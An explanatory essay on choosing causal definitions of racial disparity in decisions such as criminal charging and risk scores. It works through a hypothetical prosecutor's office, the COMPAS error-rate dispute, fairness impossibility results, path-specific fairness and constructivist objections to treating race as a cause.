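# Choosing a causal definition of racial disparity in algorithmic decisions

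## What a racial gap in decisions can mean, and the basic causal tools

A racial disparity in a decision system is a difference in how the system treats people of different races, such as in whom a bank lends to, whom a judge releases before trial, or whom a prosecutor charges. The decision-maker may be an official alone, a statistical model, or an official who has read a model's score. Researchers, auditors and courts can get different numbers from the same files because they are measuring different quantities. Someone who adopts a causal definition has to state what would need to change for the decision to be different (a person's race, the file on the prosecutor's desk, the way police patrol a neighbourhood), and which of those changes count.

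In a hypothetical prosecutor's office, prosecutors read the files of people the police have arrested and decide whether to charge them. To keep the arithmetic simple, every arrestee is Black or white, and the only other fact on file is whether the arrestee has a prior record.

| | No prior record | Prior record | All arrestees |
|---|---|---|---|
| White: share of arrestees | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| White: share charged | 30% | 60% | 39% |
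| Black: share of arrestees | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Black: share charged | 35% | 65% | 53% |

The last column is a weighted average: 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 60% = 39% for white arrestees, and 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 65% = 53% for Black arrestees. The raw gap, which is the difference in decision rates before any adjustment, is 14 points.

When a Black and a white arrestee both have a record, or neither does, the Black arrestee is 5 percentage points more likely to be charged. The remaining 9 points of the gap arise through the record, because records are 30 points more common among Black arrestees and a record raises the chance of a charge by 30 points in either group (0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09).

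Suppose 20 points of the 30-point difference in records exist only because police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily and so record offences they would have missed elsewhere. The other 10 points come from offences that equal policing would also have recorded. Of the 9 points, 6 therefore trace back to heavier policing and 3 to those offences.

### Which number is the disparity?

An auditor of the prosecutors will probably answer 5, since that is what the prosecutors themselves add. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) studies charging decisions in a real county to measure the prosecutors' own contribution, while allowing for the possibility that the police discriminated earlier.

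Someone who cares about what the whole system does to Black residents will want to add the 6 points, for a total of 11. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) gives a close parallel from hiring, in which discriminatory policing produces unequal criminal records, and equally qualified applicants then fare differently under a hiring rule that ignores race. The same could happen if the charging office adopted an algorithm that ignores race and recommends charges for 30% of people without a record and 60% of people with one. The 5 points would disappear, but the charging rates would be 39% and 48%, leaving a gap of 9 points.

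The last 3 points are harder to judge because, by stipulation, they follow from things people did, and many readers will think a prosecutor may take those into account. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) points out that even a perfect measure of crime would reflect social conditions, including the choice of what to define as a crime. An analyst persuaded by this may count all 14 points.

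More data of the same kind will not show how much of the 30-point difference in records heavier policing explains. A million more files from the office, each with the same three entries (race, record and charge), would only make the percentages more precise. The 20–10 split was an assumption, and the table would be exactly the same if heavier policing explained all 30 points or none of them.

Even the 5-point gap at equal records could arise without race having any effect on prosecutors' decisions. Suppose prosecutors also read witness statements, which the analyst never sees. If a statement raises the chance of a charge by 25 percentage points, and statements turn up 20 percentage points more often for Black arrestees than for white arrestees with the same record, the statements alone would produce a 5-point gap (0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05).

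Data of a different kind, such as complete files or patrol logs, could help to show which of these worlds is the real one. They still would not settle whether the 3 points count. Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, build this into their vocabulary. They define a bias as a direct causal effect that is unjustified, and they treat justification as an ethical question that no data can decide. A disparity, for them, is any causal effect with at least one such bias somewhere along its route. So if the extra policing is unjustified, the charging decisions show a racial disparity even when every prosecutor's use of the record is proper. (Other writers use "disparity" for the raw gap alone, which is one reason that people in these disputes talk past each other.)

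### Potential outcomes

A potential outcome is the decision or result that would occur under a stated condition, whether or not that condition occurs. For one file in the charging office, Y(b) is the decision the prosecutor would make after reading that the arrestee is Black, and Y(w) is the decision the prosecutor would make after reading that the arrestee is white. Each equals 1 if the prosecutor files a charge and 0 if not. The effect of the stated race on that file is Y(b) − Y(w). Nobody can observe both terms, because the prosecutor reads only one version of the file and decides once.

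Researchers therefore mostly settle for averages over many files, which can hide how race affected individual decisions. The average effect would be 5 percentage points if race changed the decision to the Black arrestee's disadvantage in 5 files out of 100 and made no difference in the rest. It would also be 5 points if race changed the decision to the arrestee's disadvantage in 15 files and to the arrestee's advantage in 10.

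The notation also assumes that the decision on one file does not depend on what is in the others. An office with room for only fifty cases a week would violate this assumption.

The notation Y(b) also doesn't specify what else changes when race changes. Gaebler and colleagues imagine altering the description of race in the police report after the arrest and before the prosecutor reads it, so that only perceived race (the race a decision-maker takes the person to have) changes. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, also uses the example of a prosecutor reading arrest files, and shows that potential outcomes allow wider comparisons too. We can compare a Black person and a white person who were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. We can also let location follow the usual pattern for each group, and compare a Black person arrested in Brownsville with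 a white person arrested on the Upper East Side.

Both comparisons are causal, but the choice between them can change a finding. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning and found that Hispanic voters favoured Hispanic candidates when the traits associated with ethnicity varied with it, but showed no detectable preference when those traits stayed the same. In the charging office, if the rates in the table reflect real effects, changing race alone produces a gap of 5 points, and changing race together with the distribution of records that usually goes with it produces a gap of 14.

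### Causal graphs, mediators and confounders

A causal graph is a diagram in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effect. The simplest graph for the charging office has an arrow from race to charge and a second path, race → record → charge. The arrows an analyst leaves out matter at least as much as the ones drawn in. *Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH's selection of proposals*, a study of grant review at the US National Institutes of Health, follows the usual convention that an arrow marks a possible influence and a missing arrow marks an assumption that there is none. An analyst who also specifies how each variable depends on its causes and on chance has a structural causal model, and can calculate potential outcomes from it.

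The record is a mediator here, a variable that race affects and that affects the decision. When there is a mediator, we can separate the direct effect of race from its total effect. The direct effect is how the decision changes when race changes but the other inputs to the decision stay fixed. The total effect is how the decision changes when race changes and everything it affects after a stated starting point changes as a result.

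The textbook case concerns sex rather than race. In graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, men had a 14-point advantage. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) examines how much of that advantage came directly from gender and how much came through the applicant's choice of department. Women had applied more often to the competitive departments. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) recounts that women did slightly better than men when analysts compared applicants within departments.

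A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them move together even if neither affects the other. Suppose heavy policing in a district gives more of its residents a record and also gives prosecutors more police witnesses, which makes any case from that district easier to win. People with records would then face charges more often partly because of the witnesses. Some of the table's 30-point difference between people with and without a record would not come from prosecutors reading the record, and the 9 points would overstate the effect that operates through the record.

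Analysts usually adjust for a confounder by comparing people who have the same value of it, in this case people arrested in the same district. Adjusting for a mediator in the same way removes part of the effect. Comparing only people with equal records excludes the 9 points, which is appropriate for estimating the direct effect but not the total effect.

The table doesn't show which variables are consequences of race and which are background facts. Gaebler and colleagues note that the contents of the police report come after the officer's perception of race but before the prosecutor's. The same prior record can therefore be a consequence of race in a study that begins with policing, and a background fact that needs adjusting for in a study that begins with the prosecutor.

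### Estimand, assumptions, estimator

Much confusion about disparity comes from mixing up three steps that *The ideal trial* (2024) separates. The estimand is the exact quantity researchers want to learn. Identification is the argument, based on assumptions, that the available data could reveal that quantity. Estimation is the calculation on an actual sample. According to the paper, an intuitive way to define an estimand is to describe the perfect randomized experiment that would answer the question, even if no one could run it.

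For the prosecutors, that experiment uses a coin toss to choose the race stated in each arrestee's file. The estimand is then the average of Y(b) − Y(w) over all arrestees.

Race was not randomly assigned, so an analyst who has only the office's files needs an assumption. One possible assumption is that, among arrestees with the same record, race is unrelated to the potential decisions. The hidden witness statements could make this false. If the assumption holds, the analyst can use a simple estimator that subtracts the white charging rate from the Black charging rate within each record group, then averages the two differences, weighting each by its group's share of arrestees. Both differences are 5, so the estimate is 5.

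Each step can introduce a different kind of error. With 1,000 files, half from Black and half from white arrestees, that estimate has a margin of error of about 6 points either way from chance alone, so the true figure could easily be zero. With 100,000 files, the margin falls to about 0.6 points. The error from the witness statements stays at 5 points no matter how many files are added. And if the question was about the whole process from police patrol to charge, even a perfect estimate of the direct effect of race on prosecutors' decisions would not answer it.

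*What Is Your Estimand?* (2021) urges social scientists to define the quantity they want to estimate, the estimand, without reference to any statistical model. This advice matters here because researchers commonly regress decisions on race and a list of controls, then report the coefficient on race as "the" disparity. Their choice of controls determines the estimand, perhaps without their noticing.

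### From statistical criteria to causal definitions

The best-known fairness criteria for risk scores are statistical, not causal. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that three such criteria can hold together only in special cases, and defines all three in terms of scores, outcomes and group membership. Anyone with data on those three variables can check the criteria without knowing what would have happened had a person's race, or the decision, been different.

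Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed criteria of this type and proved a limit on them. They constructed two imaginary populations. In one, the most accurate score combines a relevant feature, such as a driving record, with group membership or a close stand-in, such as the language a family speaks at home. In the other, group membership affects wealth, the chance of repaying a loan depends on wealth alone, and the most accurate score is wealth itself. The first score looks more obviously like profiling than the second. But Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that each combination of group, outcome and score has the same frequency in both populations. Any test that uses only those three variables must therefore give the same result for both scores. Seeing the underlying features also helps little unless the analyst has some view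 of what they mean or what causes them.

Causal definitions were developed partly in response to limits like this one, although experimenters were changing the names on job applications to measure discrimination well before this work. Kilbertus and colleagues used the same two populations to prove that no statistical criterion can determine, in general, whether a protected trait influences a score by a route that people have not accepted as legitimate. They proposed debating how the data were generated instead. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) also starts from the conflict among criteria and recommends tracing where a bias comes from. An analyst who takes this approach must defend a causal graph, and Traag and Waltman warn that several graphs will typically fit the same observations.

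In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) sort the causal definitions by what the analyst imagines changing. In one family, race changes. The direct effect is the change in the decision when race changes and the other inputs stay the same, which is 5 points in the charging office. The total effect also includes everything that follows from race after a chosen starting point, and is 14 points if that starting point is before the records arose. A path-specific effect includes only the causal routes the analyst selects. The direct and policing routes together give 11 points. Counterfactual fairness requires that each person's decision would have been the same if that person's race had been different, along with all that follows from it.

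For the other family of definitions, the analyst imagines changing the decision. The analyst compares people of different races who would have had the same result under a given decision, such as defendants who would all avoid rearrest if a judge released them, and checks whether the judge treats them alike. The charging table doesn't contain the data needed for this comparison.

Another approach, which can draw on either family, starts with a list of allowable factors, those held to justify different treatment, and counts only the differences that these factors don't explain. The disparity in the charging office is 5 points if the list includes the whole prior record, and 11 points if it includes only the part of the record that equal policing would also have produced.

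## What calibration and error rates can and cannot show

Public arguments about biased algorithms have mostly been about the accuracy of risk scores, not the causal effects of race. A risk score estimates how likely something is to happen, such as a new arrest within two years.

Kleinberg and colleagues give three criteria for whether such a score works equally well for two groups. The positive class is everyone for whom the event happens (here, a new arrest), and the negative class is everyone else.

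- Calibration within groups: among the people in each group who receive a given score, the share in the positive class equals that score. If 200 Black and 300 white defendants score 40%, about 80 and 120 of them will have a new arrest.
- Balance for the positive class: people in the positive class have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people in the negative class have the same average score in both groups.

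If a score of 40% meant a 50% chance of arrest for one group and a 30% chance for the other, a judge would have reason to interpret the same score differently by race. Calibration removes that reason. The balance criteria address a different complaint, that people who later behave the same way receive higher scores in one group than in the other.

### Why a score can rarely satisfy all three

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet all three criteria only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Equal base rates mean that the positive class makes up the same share of each group, and perfect prediction means that every score is either 0 or 100% and is always right. When base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as a score meets the criteria, but such a score would not help a judge.

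The proof needs only a little algebra. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its negative class and y the average score of its positive class. If ten people score 40%, their scores add up to 4, and calibration means that 4 of them are in the positive class. The same holds at every score, so the group's average score must equal p. That average is also a weighted average of x and y:

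(1 − p)x + py = p, and therefore x = p(1 − y) / (1 − p).

Let x be the average score of people with negative outcomes and y the average score of people with positive outcomes. The balance criteria require x and y to be the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, so x = 1 − y in a group with a 50% base rate and x = (1 − y)/3 in a group with a 25% base rate. Both equations hold only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and many values of x and y satisfy them.

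The argument applies to a judge's private estimates as much as to an algorithm's scores, and it holds even if the algorithm has access to race. It also holds regardless of why the base rates differ.

Meeting the three criteria only approximately doesn't avoid the problem either. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that if a score comes close to meeting all three, then either its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal, and the distance from one of those two cases shrinks to zero as the violations do. Suppose a calibrated score averages 70% for the positive class in both groups, with base rates of 50% and 25%. The negative classes must then average 30% and 10%. To cut that 20-point difference to 5 points while still meeting the other two criteria, the score would have to average 92.5% for the positive class, which would be hard to achieve when predicting future arrests.

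### The same conflict in yes-or-no predictions

Officials often turn a score into a flag by choosing a cutoff. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an identity that shows the conflict for flags:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people in the negative class who are flagged. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people in the positive class who are not flagged. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are in the positive class, and predictive parity means the PPV is equal across groups. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a given cutoff, because one group's scores may lie further above the cutoff than the other's.

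The identity follows from counting. Suppose that in both groups, 60% of flags are correct and 40% of the positive class is not flagged.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 25% |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Positive class | 500 | 250 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 150 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 100 |
| Negative class | 500 | 750 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 13% |

People in the negative class are three times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group as in the second, even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups.

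### The dispute over COMPAS

This conflict was central to a public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) called the software biased against Black people. The following rates come from the counts for defendants in Broward County, Florida, in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. ProPublica treated a score of 5 or more as a flag, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

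| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged | 59% | 35% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica emphasised the last two rows. Black defendants with no new arrest were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been flagged, and white defendants with a new arrest were much more likely than their black counterparts not to have been flagged. *Response to ProPublica*, from Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. According to Chouldechova, Northpointe argued that predictive parity was the right test and that COMPAS passed it. Anthony Flores and colleagues defended the tool by arguing that it was calibrated. The two sides also disagreed about statistical method.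 For example, ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defended including people with less than two years of follow-up in one analysis, arguing that the technique took time into account.

Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data and confirmed that COMPAS was roughly calibrated and met predictive parity at cutoffs like ProPublica's, but had very different error rates for Black and white defendants. The error rates also differed at the higher cutoff preferred by critics, who had called ProPublica's too low.

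Given the base rates, some difference in false positive rates was unavoidable. If COMPAS had been as reliable for white defendants as it was for Black defendants, with 63% of flags correct and 28% of reoffenders missed, the false positive rates would still have been 45% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants. An unavoidable difference can still be harmful. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives flagged defendants the longest penalty allowed and everyone else the shortest. If the longest penalty were 30 days in jail and the shortest were no jail time, then among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants would spend about 6 more days in jail on average than white defendants (30 × 0.214). Error rates are good evidence of who is harmed by mistakes, whatever caused the mistakes.

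A designer can choose which difference between groups to accept. Chouldechova calculates that COMPAS would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%, to bring the Black false positive rate down to the white rate while keeping positive predictive values equal. She suggests that letting the predictive values differ may sometimes be better, for example by using a different cutoff for each group.

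### Why these measures do not identify a cause

The COMPAS table doesn't show why the base rates differ. A new arrest is not the same as a new offence, and Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose half of each group reoffends, but police catch every reoffender in one group and only half in the other. The recorded base rates would be 50% and 25%, as in the counting example above. A score calibrated to arrests would rate the more closely policed group as riskier and pass the calibration check.

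Other gaps in the data come from decisions before and after the arrest. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a score can look fair among arrestees even if police targeted one group for arrest in the first place. They also note that people whom a judge keeps in jail have no opportunity for a new arrest, so nobody observes how they would have behaved if released. (Some later criteria define error rates in terms of that counterfactual outcome.)

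Adjusting for recorded factors doesn't isolate the direct effect of race on the score either. Among defendants with no new arrest, Chouldechova found that the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high. But COMPAS also uses questionnaire answers, which the adjustment leaves out and which could account for some or all of the remaining difference.

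Even perfect outcome data would not settle the causal question. Hardt and colleagues show this with two imaginary populations. To see how they made the populations match, suppose a lender predicts repayment in both, with group membership coded as +1 or −1.

In the first population, 88% of one group and 12% of the other repay. The lender sees a measure of financial activity, which is centred on +1 for people who repay and −1 for people who do not, with random noise added. The most accurate score is activity plus group, because the log-odds of repayment are twice that sum. In the second population, the log-odds of repayment are twice a person's wealth, so the most accurate score is wealth alone. Hardt and colleagues gave wealth the same distribution within each group as the sum of activity and group has in the first population, so the two populations match.

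An audit finds the same thing in both populations, that people with equal scores are equally likely to repay whatever their group, but the error rates differ between groups. The lender can equalise the error rates in both by subtracting the group term from the score, but this has opposite effects. In the first population, the score then contains only financial activity, so the lender stops using group membership. In the second, the score becomes wealth minus group, so the lender starts treating people of equal wealth differently, which Hardt and colleagues call "corrective discrimination".

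Kilbertus and colleagues define this difference causally. A resolving variable is a variable that the protected trait influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. A score shows unresolved discrimination if a causal path leads from the trait to the score without passing through a resolving variable. If people accept financial activity and wealth as reasons for lending, the most accurate score shows unresolved discrimination in the first population, where group membership enters the score separately, but not in the second.

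Kilbertus and colleagues also use resolving variables to describe a causal version of equal error rates. If the true outcome is the only resolving variable, race is allowed to affect the prediction only through that outcome. Equal error rates in the data do not establish this, because they are a statistical pattern that does not identify the causal paths behind it.

Data can sometimes distinguish causal graphs if we assume faithfulness, which means that any statistical independence between variables follows from the structure of the graph and not from a numerical coincidence. The two populations violate this assumption, but Kilbertus and colleagues argue that they are not a contrived exception, because violations arise naturally when people design predictors. An accurate score already includes all the information that group membership gives about repayment, so group and repayment are independent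 among people with equal scores, even if one directly affects the other.

Hardt and colleagues recommend treating unequal error rates as a reason to investigate. They don't regard the result of their own proposed test as proof that an algorithm is fair or unfair.

### Can causal paths reconcile the criteria?

*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) offers a causal answer to the closely related conflict between statistical parity and predictive parity. Statistical parity requires predictions to be independent of race, so an algorithm that flags people, for example, must flag the same share of each group. The paper uses predictive parity in a broad sense that includes calibration, which requires the outcome to be independent of race among people with the same prediction. Both can hold only in the special case where race and the outcome are statistically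 independent.

They propose judging each causal path from race separately. If a path is not permitted, race must have no effect on the prediction along it. If a path is permitted (they borrow the legal term "business necessity"), the effect of race on the prediction must equal its effect on the real outcome along the same path. Earlier work on path-specific fairness set the first requirement but let permitted effects be any size.

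Suppose the charging office from the earlier example adopts a score that predicts whether prosecutors will charge an arrestee. Of the 14-point gap in prosecutors' actual decisions, 5 points came directly from race, 6 from heavier policing and 3 from other recorded offences. If those figures are true causal effects, the rule gives a different target for each set of permitted paths.

| Permitted paths | Required gap in average scores |
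|---|---|
| None | 0 points |
| Offences that equal policing would also have recorded | 3 points |
| The whole prior record | 9 points |
| All paths, including the direct one | 14 points |

Permitting no effect of race on the score leads to statistical parity, and permitting every effect leads to predictive parity. To explain the second result, Plečko and Bareinboim split any departure from predictive parity into two terms. The first is the effect of race on the real outcome among people with a given prediction, which the score's designer cannot change. The second depends on which people receive that prediction, which the designer can change. The terms cancel only if the score reflects race's effect on the outcome.

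The choices in between satisfy neither original criterion. If the office permits the whole record but no direct effect, it can score everyone without a record at 30% and everyone with one at 60%. Average scores for Black and white arrestees then differ by 9 points, which violates statistical parity. At each score, prosecutors charge Black arrestees 5 points more often than white arrestees, which violates predictive parity. So the framework shows how the two criteria are related, but it does not allow a score to satisfy both.

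Plečko and Bareinboim found the same conflict when they built predictors from the COMPAS data with four different sets of permitted paths. With no paths permitted, the racial gap in predictions was smallest and the departure from predictive parity was largest. With every path except the direct one permitted, the gap was largest, the departure was smallest, and the predictions were more accurate. Choosing which paths to permit therefore means choosing how to trade off the racial gap against predictive parity. They expect "societal consensus and legal requirements" to settle that choice in most cases, which seems optimistic for criminal records, because people disagree about whether to permit paths that run through them.

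The method also needs a causal graph with no hidden confounders. The analyst has to sort variables into those that race may affect and those that merely vary with it. Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a variable that race does not affect. Someone who thinks housing discrimination shapes where people live would put zip code in the first group, and could get a different answer from the same data.

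Their analysis of COMPAS depends heavily on which variables their graph includes. They imagine a court that permits only differences due to age and sex, and estimate that race has a direct effect of 6 percentage points, give or take 3, on COMPAS predictions. The direct effect on actual reoffending was close to zero. They conclude that the predictions violate anti-discrimination doctrines. But "direct" means any effect that does not pass through the variables in their graph, which are age, sex, juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge. The graph again omits the questionnaire answers, so some or all of the 6 points could come through them.

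A stricter version of the rule may also be impossible to meet. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that a suitable predictor exists for any set of permitted paths, but they require effects to match only on average. Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, adapt the idea to continuous traits such as age and impose the requirements at every value of the variables. They work out when a predictor can meet all the requirements and offer an algorithm that trades one off against the other when none can.

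None of this settles the argument between ProPublica and Northpointe, because ProPublica's complaint was about error rates, not statistical parity. The rule also uses the recorded outcome as its standard on every permitted path. If the outcome is a new arrest and police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, a score that follows the rule will reproduce any effect of that policing that runs through a permitted path.

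## Deciding what a change of race means

Any causal comparison between races assumes that a person's race could have been different. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland argued that race cannot be a cause, because a cause must be something that could, at least in principle, be a treatment in an experiment. His slogan was "no causation without manipulation". Nobody can assign a patient a race the way a doctor can give or withhold a drug.

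Another problem is that almost everything an analyst might want to hold constant comes after race and may be a result of it. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, explains this with a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up to find out how New York treats a white man. To imagine a Murphy who really was white, we would have to change his life from birth, including his schooling, his speech and perhaps his humour.

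Some critics think Holland confused a practical difficulty with a conceptual one. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) borrows a comparison with smoking from the philosopher Naftali Weinberger. Researchers are not allowed to make people smoke, but they can still learn what smoking does by comparing smokers with similar non-smokers. For race, though, the analyst has to say what makes two people similar, and most of the later dispute is about that.

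### Perceived race and bundles of sticks

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, avoid Holland's problem by studying the decision-maker instead of the person the decision is about. The treatment is perceived race, as in the potential outcomes Y(b) and Y(w) of the charging example.

This also determines when the treatment occurs. In *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner suggests that it occurs when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. An analyst can adjust for facts settled before then, but later ones may be consequences of the perception.

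A lawsuit that Kohler-Hausmann describes shows why the date matters. The US Justice Department accused a North Carolina sheriff's office of targeting Latino drivers, and its expert analysed 20,059 traffic-stop forms to see what happened to drivers after deputies stopped them. The judge objected that the analysis left out facts such as how drivers responded to the police. But a deputy sees that response only after seeing the driver, and may have provoked it or described it unfairly. Adjusting for the response could hide the discrimination the analysis was meant to find.

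Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that the approach depends on a willingness to "exonerate the decider" from responsibility for earlier events. For example, it does not hold a prosecutor responsible for a record that police discrimination produced. The approach also assumes that how a decision-maker learns someone's race makes no difference, so a prosecutor who reads "Black" on a form is assumed to respond the same way as one who infers it from a name.

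Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, propose dividing race into elements and studying those that a researcher can vary, for example by showing people a racial cue. They prefer to speak of signals, because an experimenter controls the name on a file but not what the reader makes of it. (Most audits that change names or labels follow this logic.)

Kohler-Hausmann worries that changing one component of race may change how the components relate to each other. Mossé and colleagues give the example of an experiment that sends so many résumés from applicants called Jamal to employers in one city that they change their minds about what the name signifies. They think researchers can usually ignore this effect in small experiments, but might not be able to when they study a sweeping policy change.

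### The constructivist objection

Kohler-Hausmann argues that the debate about manipulation leaves out the deeper problem of what race is. Even if experimenters could change perceived race at will, they could not say what they had changed without knowing what race is.

Her argument starts from social constructivism, the view that racial categories come from a history of slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregation, not from natural divisions between people. Skin colour and ancestry may mark who belongs to a category, but that history gives them their meaning. Treating race as skin colour or a name in an experiment therefore confuses a marker of race with race itself.

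Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, distinguish causing something from being part of it, using Catholicism as their example. Sunday Mass and the authority of the Pope help to make Catholicism what it is; they are not effects of it in the way that a broken window is an effect of a thrown rock. Catholicism would hardly change if one Catholic stopped going to Mass. But if all Catholics switched to Saturday services at a synagogue, "Catholic" would mean something else, and we couldn't assume that being Catholic would affect people's lives as it does now.

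Causal graphs rely on modularity, the assumption that an analyst can change one causal link while the others stay as they are. The usual graph of admissions at Berkeley has one arrow from sex to choice of department and another from sex to admission. To separate the two effects, the analyst must assume that sex would remain the same if men and women chose departments in the same way. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association between men and mathematics is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society. They would first diagram what makes up the category, then argue about which treatment is unfair.

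If neighbourhood and criminal record are also part of what a racial category is, an analysis that holds them fixed removes part of race and measures only the effect of what remains.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* that switching to perceived race doesn't avoid the objection. They imagine a society that believes in witches, and a researcher who shows people there a woman waving a stick and moving her lips. Observers see a witch casting a spell if she has warts and a pointed hat, and a woman talking to herself if she doesn't. They see different behaviour even though her movements are identical in both scenes.

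Real perceptions of race can work in a similar way. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite experiments in which people were more likely to see a push as violent when the person pushing was Black, and more likely to classify someone as Black when the person wore low-status clothes. A prosecutor who reads that an arrest took place in Brownsville may find the location unsurprising for a Black arrestee and surprising for a white one. Two files that list the same location may therefore still differ in how surprising that location seems to the prosecutor.

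The standard estimand compares Y(b, x) with Y(w, x), where x is the same record in both files. They therefore replace it with a comparison of Y(b, bx) and Y(w, wx), where bx and wx are the record as a prosecutor understands it when the arrestee is Black or white, respectively.

In the charging example, 60% of Black arrestees have a record, and a third of those have one only because of heavier policing. Suppose prosecutors know this and want to charge people as they would if policing had been equal. They charge 30% of people without a record and 60% of white arrestees with one, but only 50% of Black arrestees with one (two thirds at 60% and one third at 30%). An audit that compares people with equal records would show a 10-point disadvantage for white arrestees with a record. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that a result like this shows discrimination against white people only if prosecutors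 ought to give the same record the same weight regardless of race. The audit cannot be used to decide whether they should, because comparing people with equal records already assumes an answer.

Gaebler and colleagues separate prosecutors' own discrimination from discrimination at earlier stages. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also object that the two are not really separate, because the earlier discrimination helped to create the associations prosecutors now have with Blackness. This seems right as history, but it doesn't make the measurement meaningless. If prosecutors are harsher towards Black arrestees because of associations they absorbed from decades of unequal policing, changing the stated race in a file will still reveal the harsher treatment.

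### Why the direct effect depends on the graph

In *Direct Effects* (Phenomenal World, 2020), Lily Hu applies the objection to the direct effect in particular. She imagines two analysts studying race and wages who agree that employers steer Black and white workers into different parts of the labour market. One draws the worker's position in that market as a separate point in the graph, while the other treats it as part of how race affects wages and draws a single arrow. The analysts agree about every causal fact, yet the first will report a smaller direct effect of race.

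The same could happen to the 5 points in the charging office. Suppose 2 of them arise because prosecutors assume that Black arrestees are less likely to have a steady job. An analyst who treats that assumption as a mediator gets a direct effect of 3 points, and one who leaves it out gets 5. With enough mediators, the direct effect could fall to zero even though prosecutors would be treating Black arrestees as before.

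Hu argues that we can't stop this by defining the direct effect as whatever racial hostility causes, because no list of controls can guarantee that hostility is all that remains. In a résumé experiment, a gap between applicants called Jamal and Greg looks like evidence of racial hostility, but a gap between applicants called Katie and Claire would not suggest hostility towards Claires. The first interpretation is plausible because of something we already know about race.

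Hu does accept that the Jamal result is evidence of discrimination, because she thinks people with equal résumés should have equal chances of a job. Experimenters match applicants on work history but not on favourite colour because they have a view about what should matter to an employer.

### One experiment, several effects of race

Leavitt replies that both sides have accepted an unnecessary premise, that an effect of race must hold everything else equal. He defines a family of effects, all built from the same potential outcomes. Let Yᵢ(b, v) be decision i when the file describes a Black arrestee with other facts v, such as a prior record, and let Yᵢ(w, v) be the decision when the file describes a white arrestee with those facts. With N decisions, the two extremes of the family are:

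All-else-equal effect = (1/N) Σᵢ Σᵥ ρ(v) [Yᵢ(b, v) − Yᵢ(w, v)]

Within-race effect = (1/N) Σᵢ [Σᵥ q_b(v) Yᵢ(b, v) − Σᵥ q_w(v) Yᵢ(w, v)]

For the all-else-equal effect, we subtract at each value of v and then average the differences, using the same weights ρ(v) for both races. For the within-race effect, we first average within each race, weighting by q_b(v) and q_w(v), the shares of Black and white people who have the facts v, and then subtract.

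If the charging rates reflect real effects, the all-else-equal effect is 5 points regardless of the weights, because the difference is 5 points both with and without a record. The within-race effect is 14 points, because each group's own weights reproduce its overall charging rate.

The within-race effect equals the raw gap here, but the two can differ. Suppose the 5 points come from witness statements that the analyst never sees. Changing the stated race alone would then have no effect, and changing race together with the usual distribution of records would have an effect of 9 points, but the raw gap would still be 14.

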